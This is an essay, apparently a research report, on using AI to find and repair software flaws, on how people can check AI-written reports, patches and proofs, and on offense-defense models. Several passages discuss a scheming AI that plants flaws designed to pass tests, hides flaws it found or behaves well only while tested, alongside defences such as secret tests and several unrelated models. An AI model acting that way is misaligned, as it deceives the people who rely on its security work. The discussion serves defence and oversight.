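The United States Government (2017) published a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which sets out its rules for deciding whether to disclose or use newly discovered flaws that aren't publicly known. "Equities" here means the interests at stake. Agencies are to give priority to the public's interest in security and disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it. The NSA, which has an obvious interest in using flaws, also serves as the secretariat that oversees the process, according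 to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017).

An AI that repaired every flaw it found would take away the government's choice between fixing a flaw and keeping it secret to exploit. An agency following a terrorist group through a flaw in the group's phones would lose track of the group. The repairs would also make everyone's servers safer, including those of a repressive state's secret police.

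One reply is that governments can't count on keeping a flaw to themselves. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House released the charter after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, which others then used in widespread attacks. AI increases this risk by making the same flaw easier for others to find. Suppose the chance that someone else finds it is 1 per cent each month, or about 11 per cent over a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10 per cent, the yearly chance rises to about 72 per cent. Healey and Daniel argue that the American process needs to change because AI will soon find a very large number of flaws.

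While flaws are plentiful, AI also makes it easier for an agency to replace any flaw it discloses, so the agency loses less by disclosing one. But if AI made common software so secure that new flaws became rare, each one would be worth more to an agency, which would have a stronger reason to keep it secret.

Agencies that exploit some security flaws also need others repaired. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that an internal NSA communications system went down while the agency was patching a flaw found with heavy AI assistance.

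Repressive states also lose something when software flaws are repaired, because their police use those flaws to break into opponents' phones. But a state that can order telephone companies to hand over messages doesn't need flaws to read them. It keeps most of its surveillance and gets safer servers, which is a drawback of hardening common software. The claim that everyone would agree to the repairs is therefore too strong. Most users want them, but some governments and criminals have good reasons to oppose them.

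### Outsiders who need to look in

The measures that protect an AI lab's model weights from spies also make it harder for an employee to prove to a regulator or journalist that the company has hidden a worrying test result.

Security measures can also keep rival governments from learning about each other's progress. A government that can't find out that its competitor is years away from a dangerous system may assume the worst, which gives it more reason to cut corners on safety. Spying can even serve as a crude check on whether the parties to a treaty are keeping their promises.

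Rogaway mentions a break-in that served the public. In 1971 activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took files that exposed the bureau's surveillance of political dissent. He tells the story to show what mass surveillance would prevent today, since the police would quickly catch the burglars, but better locks would also have prevented the 1971 burglary.

A secure laboratory can still let inspectors in, which answers this objection. They need to test a model and read its records, and they can do both on the laboratory's own machines without copying the weights. Good security can make their work easier, because records that staff can't alter are better evidence. Inspectors are also safer than spies, who may take the weights as well as the test results.

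However, the laboratory has to agree to inspections, or a law has to require them. If a laboratory improves its security without such an agreement or law, it becomes harder to hold to account. Governments that help laboratories with their defences could ask for inspection rights in return, and it would be sensible to ask before the defences are finished.

### Who counts as authorised

The definition of a vulnerability depends on what a system's owner permits. It works well when everyone agrees on who the owner is and that the owner's permission is what counts, but sometimes people disagree about these things.

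In a 2014 speech that Rogaway discusses, James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned that encryption was causing the police to "go dark", meaning that officers could get a valid warrant and still be unable to read a suspect's messages. One remedy is *key escrow*, in which someone keeps a copy of the keys for the authorities to use. The American government tried to introduce this in the 1990s with a device called the Clipper Chip, which Rogaway says failed completely. Comey's case depends on treating privacy as a personal good that conflicts with collective security. Rogaway sets out a rival view, in which privacy is also a social good and improves security as often as it gets in the way.

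Suppose someone tells an AI to remove every way an unauthorised person could read messages on a system that keeps copies of users' keys in escrow. A police officer with a warrant would say that access through those keys is authorised. A user who never agreed to the escrow would call it a security hole, and an engineer might add that a thief who stole the keys could read everything. The AI can't find out who is right by studying the code.

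Locks on devices raise the same problem. The owner of a phone might use the memory error in FFmpeg to install programs that the manufacturer forbids. The manufacturer would call this an attack, even though she owns the phone. Repairing the error protects her from criminals but also stops her from using it to get around the lock.

In reply, supporters can distinguish access that someone designed from access that nobody intended. Nobody put the memory error in FFmpeg to let in the police or phone owners. Developers could limit the AI to fixing errors of this kind, where a program does something its makers never meant it to do, and leave escrowed keys and device locks to courts, legislatures and customers. The AI would still have a great deal to repair. The limit does favour manufacturers over phone owners, but people can set it in advance and argue about it openly, and the AI doesn't need a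 view of its own.

Of the three claims, only the specification claim holds, and only after people have decided whose permission counts and which systems come first. They can then tell an AI what a correct repair is without teaching it what is good. An AI with poor judgement is therefore better suited to repairing the memory error than to working on the treaty. An AI with harmful aims would be unsafe in either job unless people could check its work.

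## What can and cannot be checked in a report, a patch or a proof

An AI that works on security may report a flaw, write a patch, prove that a program has some property, or claim that a program has no flaws left. People can check some of these outputs much better than others, as the memory error in FFmpeg shows.

The real error is subtler than the simplified version with 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a popular video format divides each picture into *slices*, and each slice into small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it checks a table to see whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. Each entry in the table can hold a slice number from 0 to 65,535. Before FFmpeg starts, it sets every entry to 65,535 to mean "no slice here".

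Ordinary video has only a few slices per picture, so the slice numbers never reach 65,535. But an attacker can build a picture with 65,536 slices, the last of which is numbered 65,535. When FFmpeg reaches a block in that slice that has no neighbour, it reads 65,535 from the table, treats this as a match, and writes outside the memory it set aside.

### Confirming a report

The proof of concept for this error is a video file containing one such picture. A maintainer can open it in FFmpeg while running AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. If the tool reports an error, the error is real, whatever the motives of the AI that found it. Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say that the tool perfectly separates real memory errors from imaginary ones. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser turned out to be real.

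The maintainer should run the demonstration on an isolated machine, because an untrusted AI could have put something else in the file. Anthropic had one researcher confirm its first Firefox bug on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues then confirmed it again. Running the demonstration on a repaired copy of the program also helps, because if it still works there, it doesn't depend on the reported flaw. Anthropic uses this comparison in one of its tests of AI hacking ability, which a program scores without a human or AI judge.

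A real bug may have nothing to do with security. Anthropic counts only 22 of the 112 Firefox bugs as vulnerabilities. People also have to judge how serious a flaw is. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, and Anthropic says 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent deserved such a rating. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg error would be hard to turn into a working attack, which the crash alone doesn't show.

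Memory errors are the easiest kind of flaw to confirm, and mistakes in access permissions are harder. If an AI reports that nurses can open the records of patients on other wards, a demonstration can show that they can, but not whether the hospital authorised them to.

A developer can accept a report from an AI it distrusts if the report includes a demonstration and the program's owner agrees that the behaviour is wrong. Without a demonstration, the maintainer has to investigate the claim from scratch.

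### Testing a patch

Anthropic recommends testing an AI's patch by running the proof of concept again and then running the program's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken anything else. It calls passing both checks the minimum for a plausible patch, and advises maintainers to review the code as closely as they would any outsider's.

Three possible patches for FFmpeg show why that review is necessary:

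- One patch refuses any picture with exactly 65,536 slices. The proof of concept stops working, but a picture with 65,537 slices also contains a slice numbered 65,535, so the attacker only has to add one more.
- Another refuses any picture with more than 100 slices. This removes the danger, but an unusual, perfectly valid video with 200 slices no longer plays.
- A third refuses any picture with more than 65,535 slices. Slice numbers then stop at 65,534 and can't be confused with the "no slice here" number.

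All three patches would pass both checks if the existing tests contained only ordinary video. To see that the last one is the best, a maintainer has to understand why FFmpeg crashed.

A program may crash somewhere other than where the mistake is. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes such a case, handled by Google DeepMind's patching agent. The crash report showed a program writing past the end of its memory, but the cause was faulty bookkeeping elsewhere, in the code that read a structured text file. A patch at the point of the crash might have stopped that crash without fixing the bookkeeping.

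CodeMender runs further checks, such as feeding the program odd inputs, comparing its behaviour before and after the change, and having a second AI criticise the patch. People still reviewed every patch before Google submitted it. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google now sends CodeMender's patches to open-source projects that use its free bug-finding service. Google's engineers review these too, but the company calls this temporary. If they stop, the maintainer will have to catch any rare cases the automated checks miss, such as the picture with 65,537 slices.

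### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single file that crashes FFmpeg proves that the program has a flaw. No number of harmless files can prove that it has none, because that claim covers every possible file. As Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

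Testing a sample helps estimate how often accidental failures occur. If testers open a million randomly generated videos in FFmpeg and none causes a crash, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in a million such files would. This gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose files at random and needs only one that works. Researchers had fed FFmpeg millions of random files, but according to Carlini and colleagues, every one of these tests and every human reviewer had missed the error for 16 years. A picture with 65,536 slices triggers the error, and a random file would hardly ever contain one.

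*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's line. If a piece of code has only a limited number of possible inputs, a computer can try them all. FFmpeg's table has room for only 65,536 slice numbers, so a programmer who separated out the code that compares them could test every one in a moment and would find that 65,535 goes wrong. But the programmer would first have to suspect that this code was worth separating out. Dijkstra similarly concluded from the circuit that people can't establish that something works by treating it as a sealed box, and have to use their knowledge of its structure.

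He also showed how quickly small chances of error add up. If each part of a program is correct with probability *p*, and errors in different parts are independent, all *N* parts are correct with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. A program with 1,000 parts, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct as a whole.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every possible input without testing any of them. In FFmpeg with the best of the three patches, every slice number lies between 0 and 65,534, so none equals 65,535, whatever the picture. Without the patch, nothing limits the slice numbers, so this argument fails, and someone attempting the proof would find the error at that point. A proof that FFmpeg never writes outside its memory would need a great many such steps, and a computer would check each one.

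The operating-system core seL4 has a proof on this scale. According to the seL4 project, its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code behave exactly as their specification states "and nothing more". Further proofs show that one program running on seL4 can't read or alter another's data without permission if people set the system up correctly.

The project says nobody has found a violation of the specification in the verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009, while people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but it compares parts of the same system, so better programmers or lighter use are unlikely to explain the whole difference. There is also evidence from outside the project. Researchers used about six years of computer time trying to make CompCert, a partly verified compiler, produce wrong code. As of 2011,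 it was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no such errors.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the proof depends on. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, and so do about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system. It also assumes that devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover *timing channels*, where a spying program learns something from how long an operation takes. For one part of the argument about memory, the developers had to work out the necessary conditions themselves, and they admit that "you have to trust us" to have listed them all.

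Users once had to trust the compiler too. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code does the same as the source code, so they no longer need to.

Users also don't have to trust the proof's author. A computer can easily check a proof, even if finding it took great skill, and users have to trust only a small part of seL4's main proof tool. A developer could therefore accept a proof from an AI it deeply distrusts, as long as people have read the specification and the assumptions.

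People checking a proof would have to read its specification carefully. If the specification for FFmpeg required only that it never write outside its memory, a program that played nothing would satisfy it. The specification also has to require that every valid video plays properly, which means describing the video format in mathematical terms. That would take far more work than the patch. The seL4 project runs tests even on its verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches what its developers intended.

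### The claim that no holes remain

Even a complete proof for FFmpeg wouldn't protect a video company whose administrator chose "admin" as a password. The claim that a system is secure covers all of its software, hardware and staff, and every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

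Herley also points out that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is *necessary* for security. Suppose an AI tells a hospital that its network is unsafe without another layer of encryption. If the hospital goes ten years without it and isn't attacked, it may just have been lucky. An AI trying to waste defenders' time could therefore do so more easily with general advice than with reports of particular flaws, because defenders can ask it to demonstrate a flaw.

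*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests treating security claims as Karl Popper treated scientific theories, keeping each one until someone finds a counterexample and then improving it. AI makes the search for counterexamples much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems.

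If another thousand runs reported no more flaws, OpenBSD's developers would have some reason to think that similar models couldn't easily find any, but only if they believed the AI had reported everything it found. They could test this by secretly adding known flaws to a copy of the code and seeing which ones the AI reported, although a scheming model might report those and hide the rest. Searching with several unrelated models would be better, because one might report what another had hidden. None of these checks would justify removing other defences on the AI's word.

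### Honest mistakes and planted flaws

Checks on a patch are much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate flaws. Suppose a set of tests catches 90 per cent of the errors that a well-meaning AI makes. A deceptive AI that knows the tests can choose a flaw of the kind they miss, and the tests may then catch nothing. The tests' good record on honest work is therefore weak evidence that they would stop sabotage.

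In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how well an author can hide such a flaw. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in when it translated the program that checks users' passwords. Someone reading the password program's source code would find nothing wrong, but they might notice the trick in the compiler's source code. He therefore made the compiler also insert the trick whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete the trick from the source code, and new copies of the compiler would still contain it.

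Thompson remarked that people would call the compiler's behaviour a bug if it were accidental, but that it was a "Trojan horse" because it was deliberate. The code might be the same either way, so a reviewer can't rely on it to tell what the author intended. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't write entirely themselves, and that reading the source code won't protect them. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, but a developer can't rely on that trust if the author is an AI of uncertain alignment.

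Some checks make Thompson's trick harder. People can use an unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, use the result to translate that source code again, and compare the final copy with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler contains nothing hidden, the two should be identical. The seL4 project's check on machine code would also expose a backdoor that a compiler had added to the verified kernel. But Thompson warned that a flaw hidden in the hardware's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect, and seL4's proofs rely on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

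If the AI that wrote a patch also writes its tests, passing them is very little evidence that the patch is safe, so people or an unrelated model should write some of the tests and keep them secret from that AI. Developers should also insist on small patches, because sabotage is easier to spot in three lines than in three thousand. A maintainer who sees that a patch for FFmpeg also changes how it opens network connections can refuse it.

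*Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004) takes Thompson's lecture to mean that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. For example, an operating system could stop FFmpeg from reading any file except the video it is playing. A flaw that reviewers missed would then do less damage.

### Compared with alignment research

Parts of alignment research are as easy to check as a vulnerability report. If an AI claims that a model lies when lying earns a reward, the AI can provide the question that makes the model lie, and people can put that question to the model themselves.

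Suppose the AI then proposes a training method to make the model honest. People can ask the question again and see that the model now tells the truth. But it may have learned to do so only on similar questions, much as the worst patch for FFmpeg rejects only pictures with exactly 65,536 slices. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The closest parallel to a deceptive model is sabotaged software, because a planted flaw, unlike most bugs, can be designed to stay hidden during tests.

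Alignment researchers have no equivalent of seL4's proof. They would need a precise specification of honesty and a way to prove that a huge neural network meets it. They can repeat an experiment and check its arithmetic, but they can't yet prove that a model will stay honest in situations they haven't tried.

Security workers can't prove that a large system has no flaws left, but their work is useful without that proof. Correctly fixing a flaw in FFmpeg removes one way into a great many machines, even if others remain. A developer deciding whether to give a model control of its laboratory gains much less from knowing that the model answered one question honestly.

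## One hole against full coverage: what theory says when both sides have the same AI

After a maintainer repairs a flaw in FFmpeg, attackers can search the program for another, and they may have the same AI to help them. Critics base two objections on this. The *equal-gain objection* is that an AI good at finding flaws for defenders is just as good at finding them for attackers, so defenders are no better off once both sides have it. The *coverage objection* is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to remove them all, so removing most achieves very little.

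Either objection could be right without the other. A defender with better AI than anyone else might still miss one flaw in a hundred. And if a program had only one flaw, the defender would have to find it before an attacker with the same AI did.

The coverage objection predates today's AI. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) credits Ross Anderson with a mathematical version of it. Anderson argued that having many flaws, each hard to find, favours the attacker, because finding any one of them is easier than finding them all.

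### A hundred flaws

A hypothetical example shows how strong the coverage objection is. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of missing all of them is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. If *n* flaws remain, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Flaws repaired | Flaws left | Flaws the attacker finds on average | Chance of finding at least one |
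|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

The first 50 repairs lower the chance of a find by only 7 percentage points, while the last nine in the table lower it by 35. But the average number of finds falls in proportion to the repairs. A thief who wants a laboratory's model weights may need to get in only once, so the laboratory should worry about the chance of at least one find. A criminal gang that breaks into companies year after year needs a steady supply of flaws, because its victims eventually repair the ones it uses, and halving the number of flaws halves that supply.

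The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, and that defenders' repairs are unrelated to which flaws the attacker would have found. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and both sides tend to find those early. Suppose the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and about a 1.1 per cent chance of finding each of the other 90. The attacker still finds five flaws on average. If defenders repair the ten easy flaws, the chance that the attacker finds at least one remaining flaw drops to 63 per cent, compared with 99 per cent after ten repairs in the original example. If they then repair 80 of the hard ones, it drops to just over 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the table.

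Links between flaws can also help the attacker. A programmer who misunderstood something may have made the same mistake in six places, and an attacker who sees one of them fixed will know to look for the others.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. Their model counts the zero-days an attacker can expect to hold, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't:

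*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each yield one flaw on average. The attacker finds *A* flaws, and the defender has missed each of them with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. Neither side can find more than *N*.

With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. The figure rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length does far more than double its value.

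The effort an attacker needs changes in the same way. If the defender puts in five units of effort, the attacker needs two to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs five units if the defender puts in eight, and ten if the defender puts in nine. If the defender puts in more than nine, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

The equal-gain objection is therefore too simple, because giving both sides the same improvement can favour either one, depending on how much of the software they could already search. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is less worried about AI because of the historical record. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, he argues that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity have both become far more capable, yet attacks haven't become more common relative to how much people use computers. That is some reason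 to doubt predictions of disaster, but it doesn't show where AI will put the two sides on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

Their model is also less informative about single break-ins than about averages. Suppose each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability, in a program with 100 flaws. If that probability is 50 per cent, the attacker has 25 zero-days on average. At 99 per cent the average is only one, but the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one. Both sides would have to find 99.9 per cent of the flaws for that chance to fall to about 10 per cent. Better AI could therefore reduce the supply of zero-days long before it made any one program safe from a determined attacker.

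Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that a flaw does no harm once the defender has found it. The second assumption holds only once owners have installed the patch, and they are often slow to do so. The model covers a single round of searching. They expect several rounds to give a similar result but had not studied this in depth.

Some attacks may never reach the point where more effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, on average one missile in ten gets through, or ten in 100. They leave deceptive emails for later work, but these seem more like the missiles than like software flaws. A filter that stops 99 per cent of them lets through ten out of 1,000, or 1,000 out of 100,000. A company can't train its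 staff to spot every future lie, and AI lets attackers write the emails with little effort.

### Whether the flaws run out

Defenders can find most of the flaws in a program only if the number of flaws is limited. Rescorla doubted that searching was visibly reducing that number. If it were, he reasoned, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it gets older.

He used a public vulnerability database to examine four operating systems closely, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 known flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. None showed a clear decline. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, the supply appeared to halve about every two and a half years at best, and he couldn't rule out the possibility of no decline at all.

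Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They dated each flaw from the project's record of code changes, which was slower but more reliable than using the database. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that 67.6 per cent of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

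This is better evidence than Rescorla's that flaws can run low, although OpenBSD is a favourable case. Even there, half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect a loss of interest.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but the newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. New flaws therefore keep arriving, and the number in a program levels off when defenders remove flaws as fast as developers add them. If developers add 20 flaws a year and defenders remove 30 per cent of those present, the number will level off at about 67. If AI lets defenders remove 90 per cent a year, it will level off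 at about 22. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect defenders to win decisively only if their tools find the great majority of flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones.

The estimate for OpenBSD also depended on who was searching. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found was already there during Ozment and Schechter's study, but none of the people looking at the time reported it. When human experts have found nearly all the flaws they can, a more capable AI may still find many, and the next model may find more. Flaws in unchanging software are finite, but a defender whose model finds nothing left to repair can't assume that attackers with a better model will also find nothing.

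### Whether both sides find the same flaws

When two people search a large program separately, they may find entirely different flaws. If so, the defender's repairs hardly reduce the number of flaws the attacker can use. Suppose each side finds 50 of a program's 100 flaws. If the searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have 25 that the defender missed. If 45 of the attacker's 50 are also on the defender's list, the attacker has only five left after the defender's repairs.

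Rescorla thought such overlap was rare and drew an uncomfortable conclusion. Announcing a flaw does some harm, because attackers learn about it before everyone has installed the patch. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw. He argued that announcing it reduces the expected damage from break-ins only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>secret</sub> + *C*<sub>public</sub>) > *C*<sub>public</sub>

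where *p* is the chance of rediscovery, *C*<sub>secret</sub> is the damage attackers do while only a few of them know of the flaw, and *C*<sub>public</sub> is the damage they do after the announcement. If secret use does half as much damage as public use, *p* has to be more than two-thirds.

The answer also depends on how soon rediscovery comes, since most people would rather suffer a loss later than now, a preference economists express as a *discount rate*. Using a rate of 12 per cent a year and the slow rediscovery his data suggested, Rescorla found that a flaw attackers discovered for themselves would have to be about 52 per cent more damaging than an announced one to justify the announcement. If attackers took only four months on average to rediscover it, the figure by the same formula would be about 4 per cent. AI that made rediscovery likely and quick would therefore undo most of his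 case against finding and announcing flaws. His case covered only routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and he thought research on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

People already disagreed about the overlap in 2004. On a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that in his experience, the bugs he found were very often ones others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the question hadn't received enough study.

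RAND later obtained a rare dataset of about 200 zero-days and their exploits. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that they lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, and that the chance of someone else finding and disclosing one was about 5.7 per cent a year. At that rate, an agency holding 20 zero-days would lose about one a year. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, while another quarter lasted a decade or more. Severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to disappear quickly.

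Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the set was small and possibly unusual. RAND also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so its figures would miss a second spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Brown, whose company Exodus supplied zero-days to customers, told Motherboard that a zero-day's average life was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

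These figures describe people searching mostly by hand. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people do, which would favour the defender. Two copies of one AI model are about as similar as two searchers can be, but they still won't find exactly the same flaws, because results vary from run to run and attackers can give the model different instructions. Attackers may also prefer a different model. Defenders can increase the overlap by searching many times and including the open-weight models that attackers are most likely to use.

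### Several steps and several alarms

In the table of 100 flaws, finding a flaw counts as breaking in. But an attacker who takes over a video player on one employee's computer may still need to gain wider permissions, move to another machine, find the model weights and copy them out. If the defender has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each of these five steps, counting the takeover, the attacker gets through all of them unnoticed only 33 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). Raising the chance of detection to 40 per cent a step cuts this to 8 per cent.

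Layers of defence thus reverse the coverage objection, since the attacker has to succeed at every step and the defender needs to detect only one. This is encouraging for a laboratory that can't find every flaw in its software, because even mediocre detection has many chances to catch a long attack.

The arithmetic depends on the alarms being independent. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may look like the administrator at every step. If one AI watches all five steps, it may miss the attacker at each of them for the same reason. The defender then has, in effect, a single 20 per cent chance, and the attacker goes unnoticed 80 per cent of the time. Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. But controls that run on the same operating system, or rely on the same AI model, can all fail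 for the same reason.

The defender also has to act on the alarm in time. An AI attacker might finish all five steps in the minutes it takes someone to read the first alert. Model weights are so large that copying them out can take days, which gives a laboratory more time to respond, but a company protecting a short list of passwords doesn't have that extra time.

Layered defences protect the public as a whole less well than they protect any one target. If a gang has a 33 per cent chance of getting into each of ten companies unnoticed, it has a 98 per cent chance of getting into at least one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that criminals can now profit even if most of their attacks fail. Skilled labour used to be so scarce that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used the same crude attack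 on everyone. AI agents can tailor an attack to each of thousands of victims at little extra cost, including small organisations that weren't previously worth the trouble. If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $50,000, the criminal breaks even with one success in 5,000.

A defence that fails a third of the time is much more useful to a laboratory guarding one set of model weights than to a society protecting every clinic and town hall, because the laboratory can add more layers of defence and watch them closely. Small organisations gain more from repairs to the software they share.

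### Searching first

In the calculations so far, both sides have the same information and start at the same time, but defenders often know more and can start earlier. Newman notes in the Center for AI Safety essay that defenders may have a program's source code and configuration files when attackers don't. They can also test their own systems openly, while an attacker has to avoid attention. Newman concludes that if an attacker can find a flaw, a defender should be able to find it first.

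Access to source code helps defenders most with closed-source software such as SharePoint. Attackers can also read the code of open-source software such as FFmpeg. Its defenders still have the advantage of knowing how they have set it up, but to gain an advantage on the code itself, they need to start earlier than attackers.

Brockman says that in 2026 OpenAI began by giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and he urges organisations to use that time before attackers catch up. He has a commercial interest, but the argument for a head start doesn't depend on trusting him. Suppose defenders have sole use of an AI for four months, and each month it finds 40 per cent of the remaining flaws. Of 100 flaws, it will find about 87. If owners have installed fixes for all of those, an attacker with a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the other 13 has a 49 per cent chance of finding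 at least one.

If they have installed only 60 per cent of the fixes, about 48 flaws remain open and the chance rises to 91 per cent. The true chance could be higher, because published patches show attackers where many of the 48 are. The 13 flaws that the AI missed may be safer than the calculation suggests, since an attacker using the same AI will probably have trouble finding them too. A head start therefore helps most where one organisation controls the software and can install the fixes itself, as a laboratory can on its own servers.

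Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that restricting access can only delay the threats. They mention GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which early research suggested might match the leading American models at cybersecurity. They want governments to invest in defence, including faster recovery from attacks. Rescorla also recommended moving effort from finding flaws to recovery. That advice is more convincing than his doubts about the value of finding them, because some attacks will succeed even after a very thorough search.

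Defenders would also need a new head start with each new model. A better AI will find flaws the last one missed, and if both sides get it on the same day, the defenders' earlier lead won't help them with those flaws.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Defenders can also remove flaws without finding them. A *memory-safe* language, such as Rust, prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it set aside, except in sections where the programmer has switched off the protection. If FFmpeg's developers had used such a language, the program could still have confused slice 65,535 with "no slice here", but it would have stopped with an error instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. An attacker could have crashed it with a specially made video, but couldn't have used that mistake to take over the machine.

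The best reply to the equal-gain objection is that both sides can use AI to search for flaws, but only defenders can use it to rewrite the program, which removes memory errors that neither side has found. Rewriting old software has usually cost too much, but Newman expects AI to help. Brockman writes that OpenAI has started training its models to write more secure code, aiming to eliminate some classes of flaw from new programs.

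How much a rewrite helps depends on how many of a program's flaws are memory errors. If 70 of the 100 flaws are memory errors, a perfect rewrite leaves 30, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls from 99 to 79 per cent. If only 30 are memory errors, it falls to 97 per cent. Collicutt's *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* found that most of OpenBSD's security bugs had other causes, and that the share due to memory errors was less than half what Microsoft and Mozilla had found. The count was small and informal, and Collicutt warns against drawing firm conclusions from it.

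Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has a similar history. Many of its security problems came from its use of the language C, according to a summary on daily.dev, but its longest-lived flaw, which lasted nearly 25 years, was a logic error unrelated to the language. A faithful translation into Rust would have copied that error, and a less faithful one might have added new errors.

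Rewriting also conflicts with the advice to accept only small patches from an AI that might be scheming. A compiler can check the new program for memory errors, whatever the AI intended. But it can't detect whether the AI has added a password that always works, so reviewers would have to search the entire program for one.

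## How security compares with other candidates for the first job

Even if AI helps defenders more than attackers, some other job might be a better use of it. The main alternatives are *automated alignment research*, in which AI looks for ways to make later AI systems do what people intend; tools for forecasting and collective judgement; tools for negotiating treaties and checking compliance; and defence against pandemics. Choosing between them means weighing how much later work depends on the job, how far people have to trust the AI that does it, how well they can check the results, and how much of the work others would do anyway.

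### Where two plans put security

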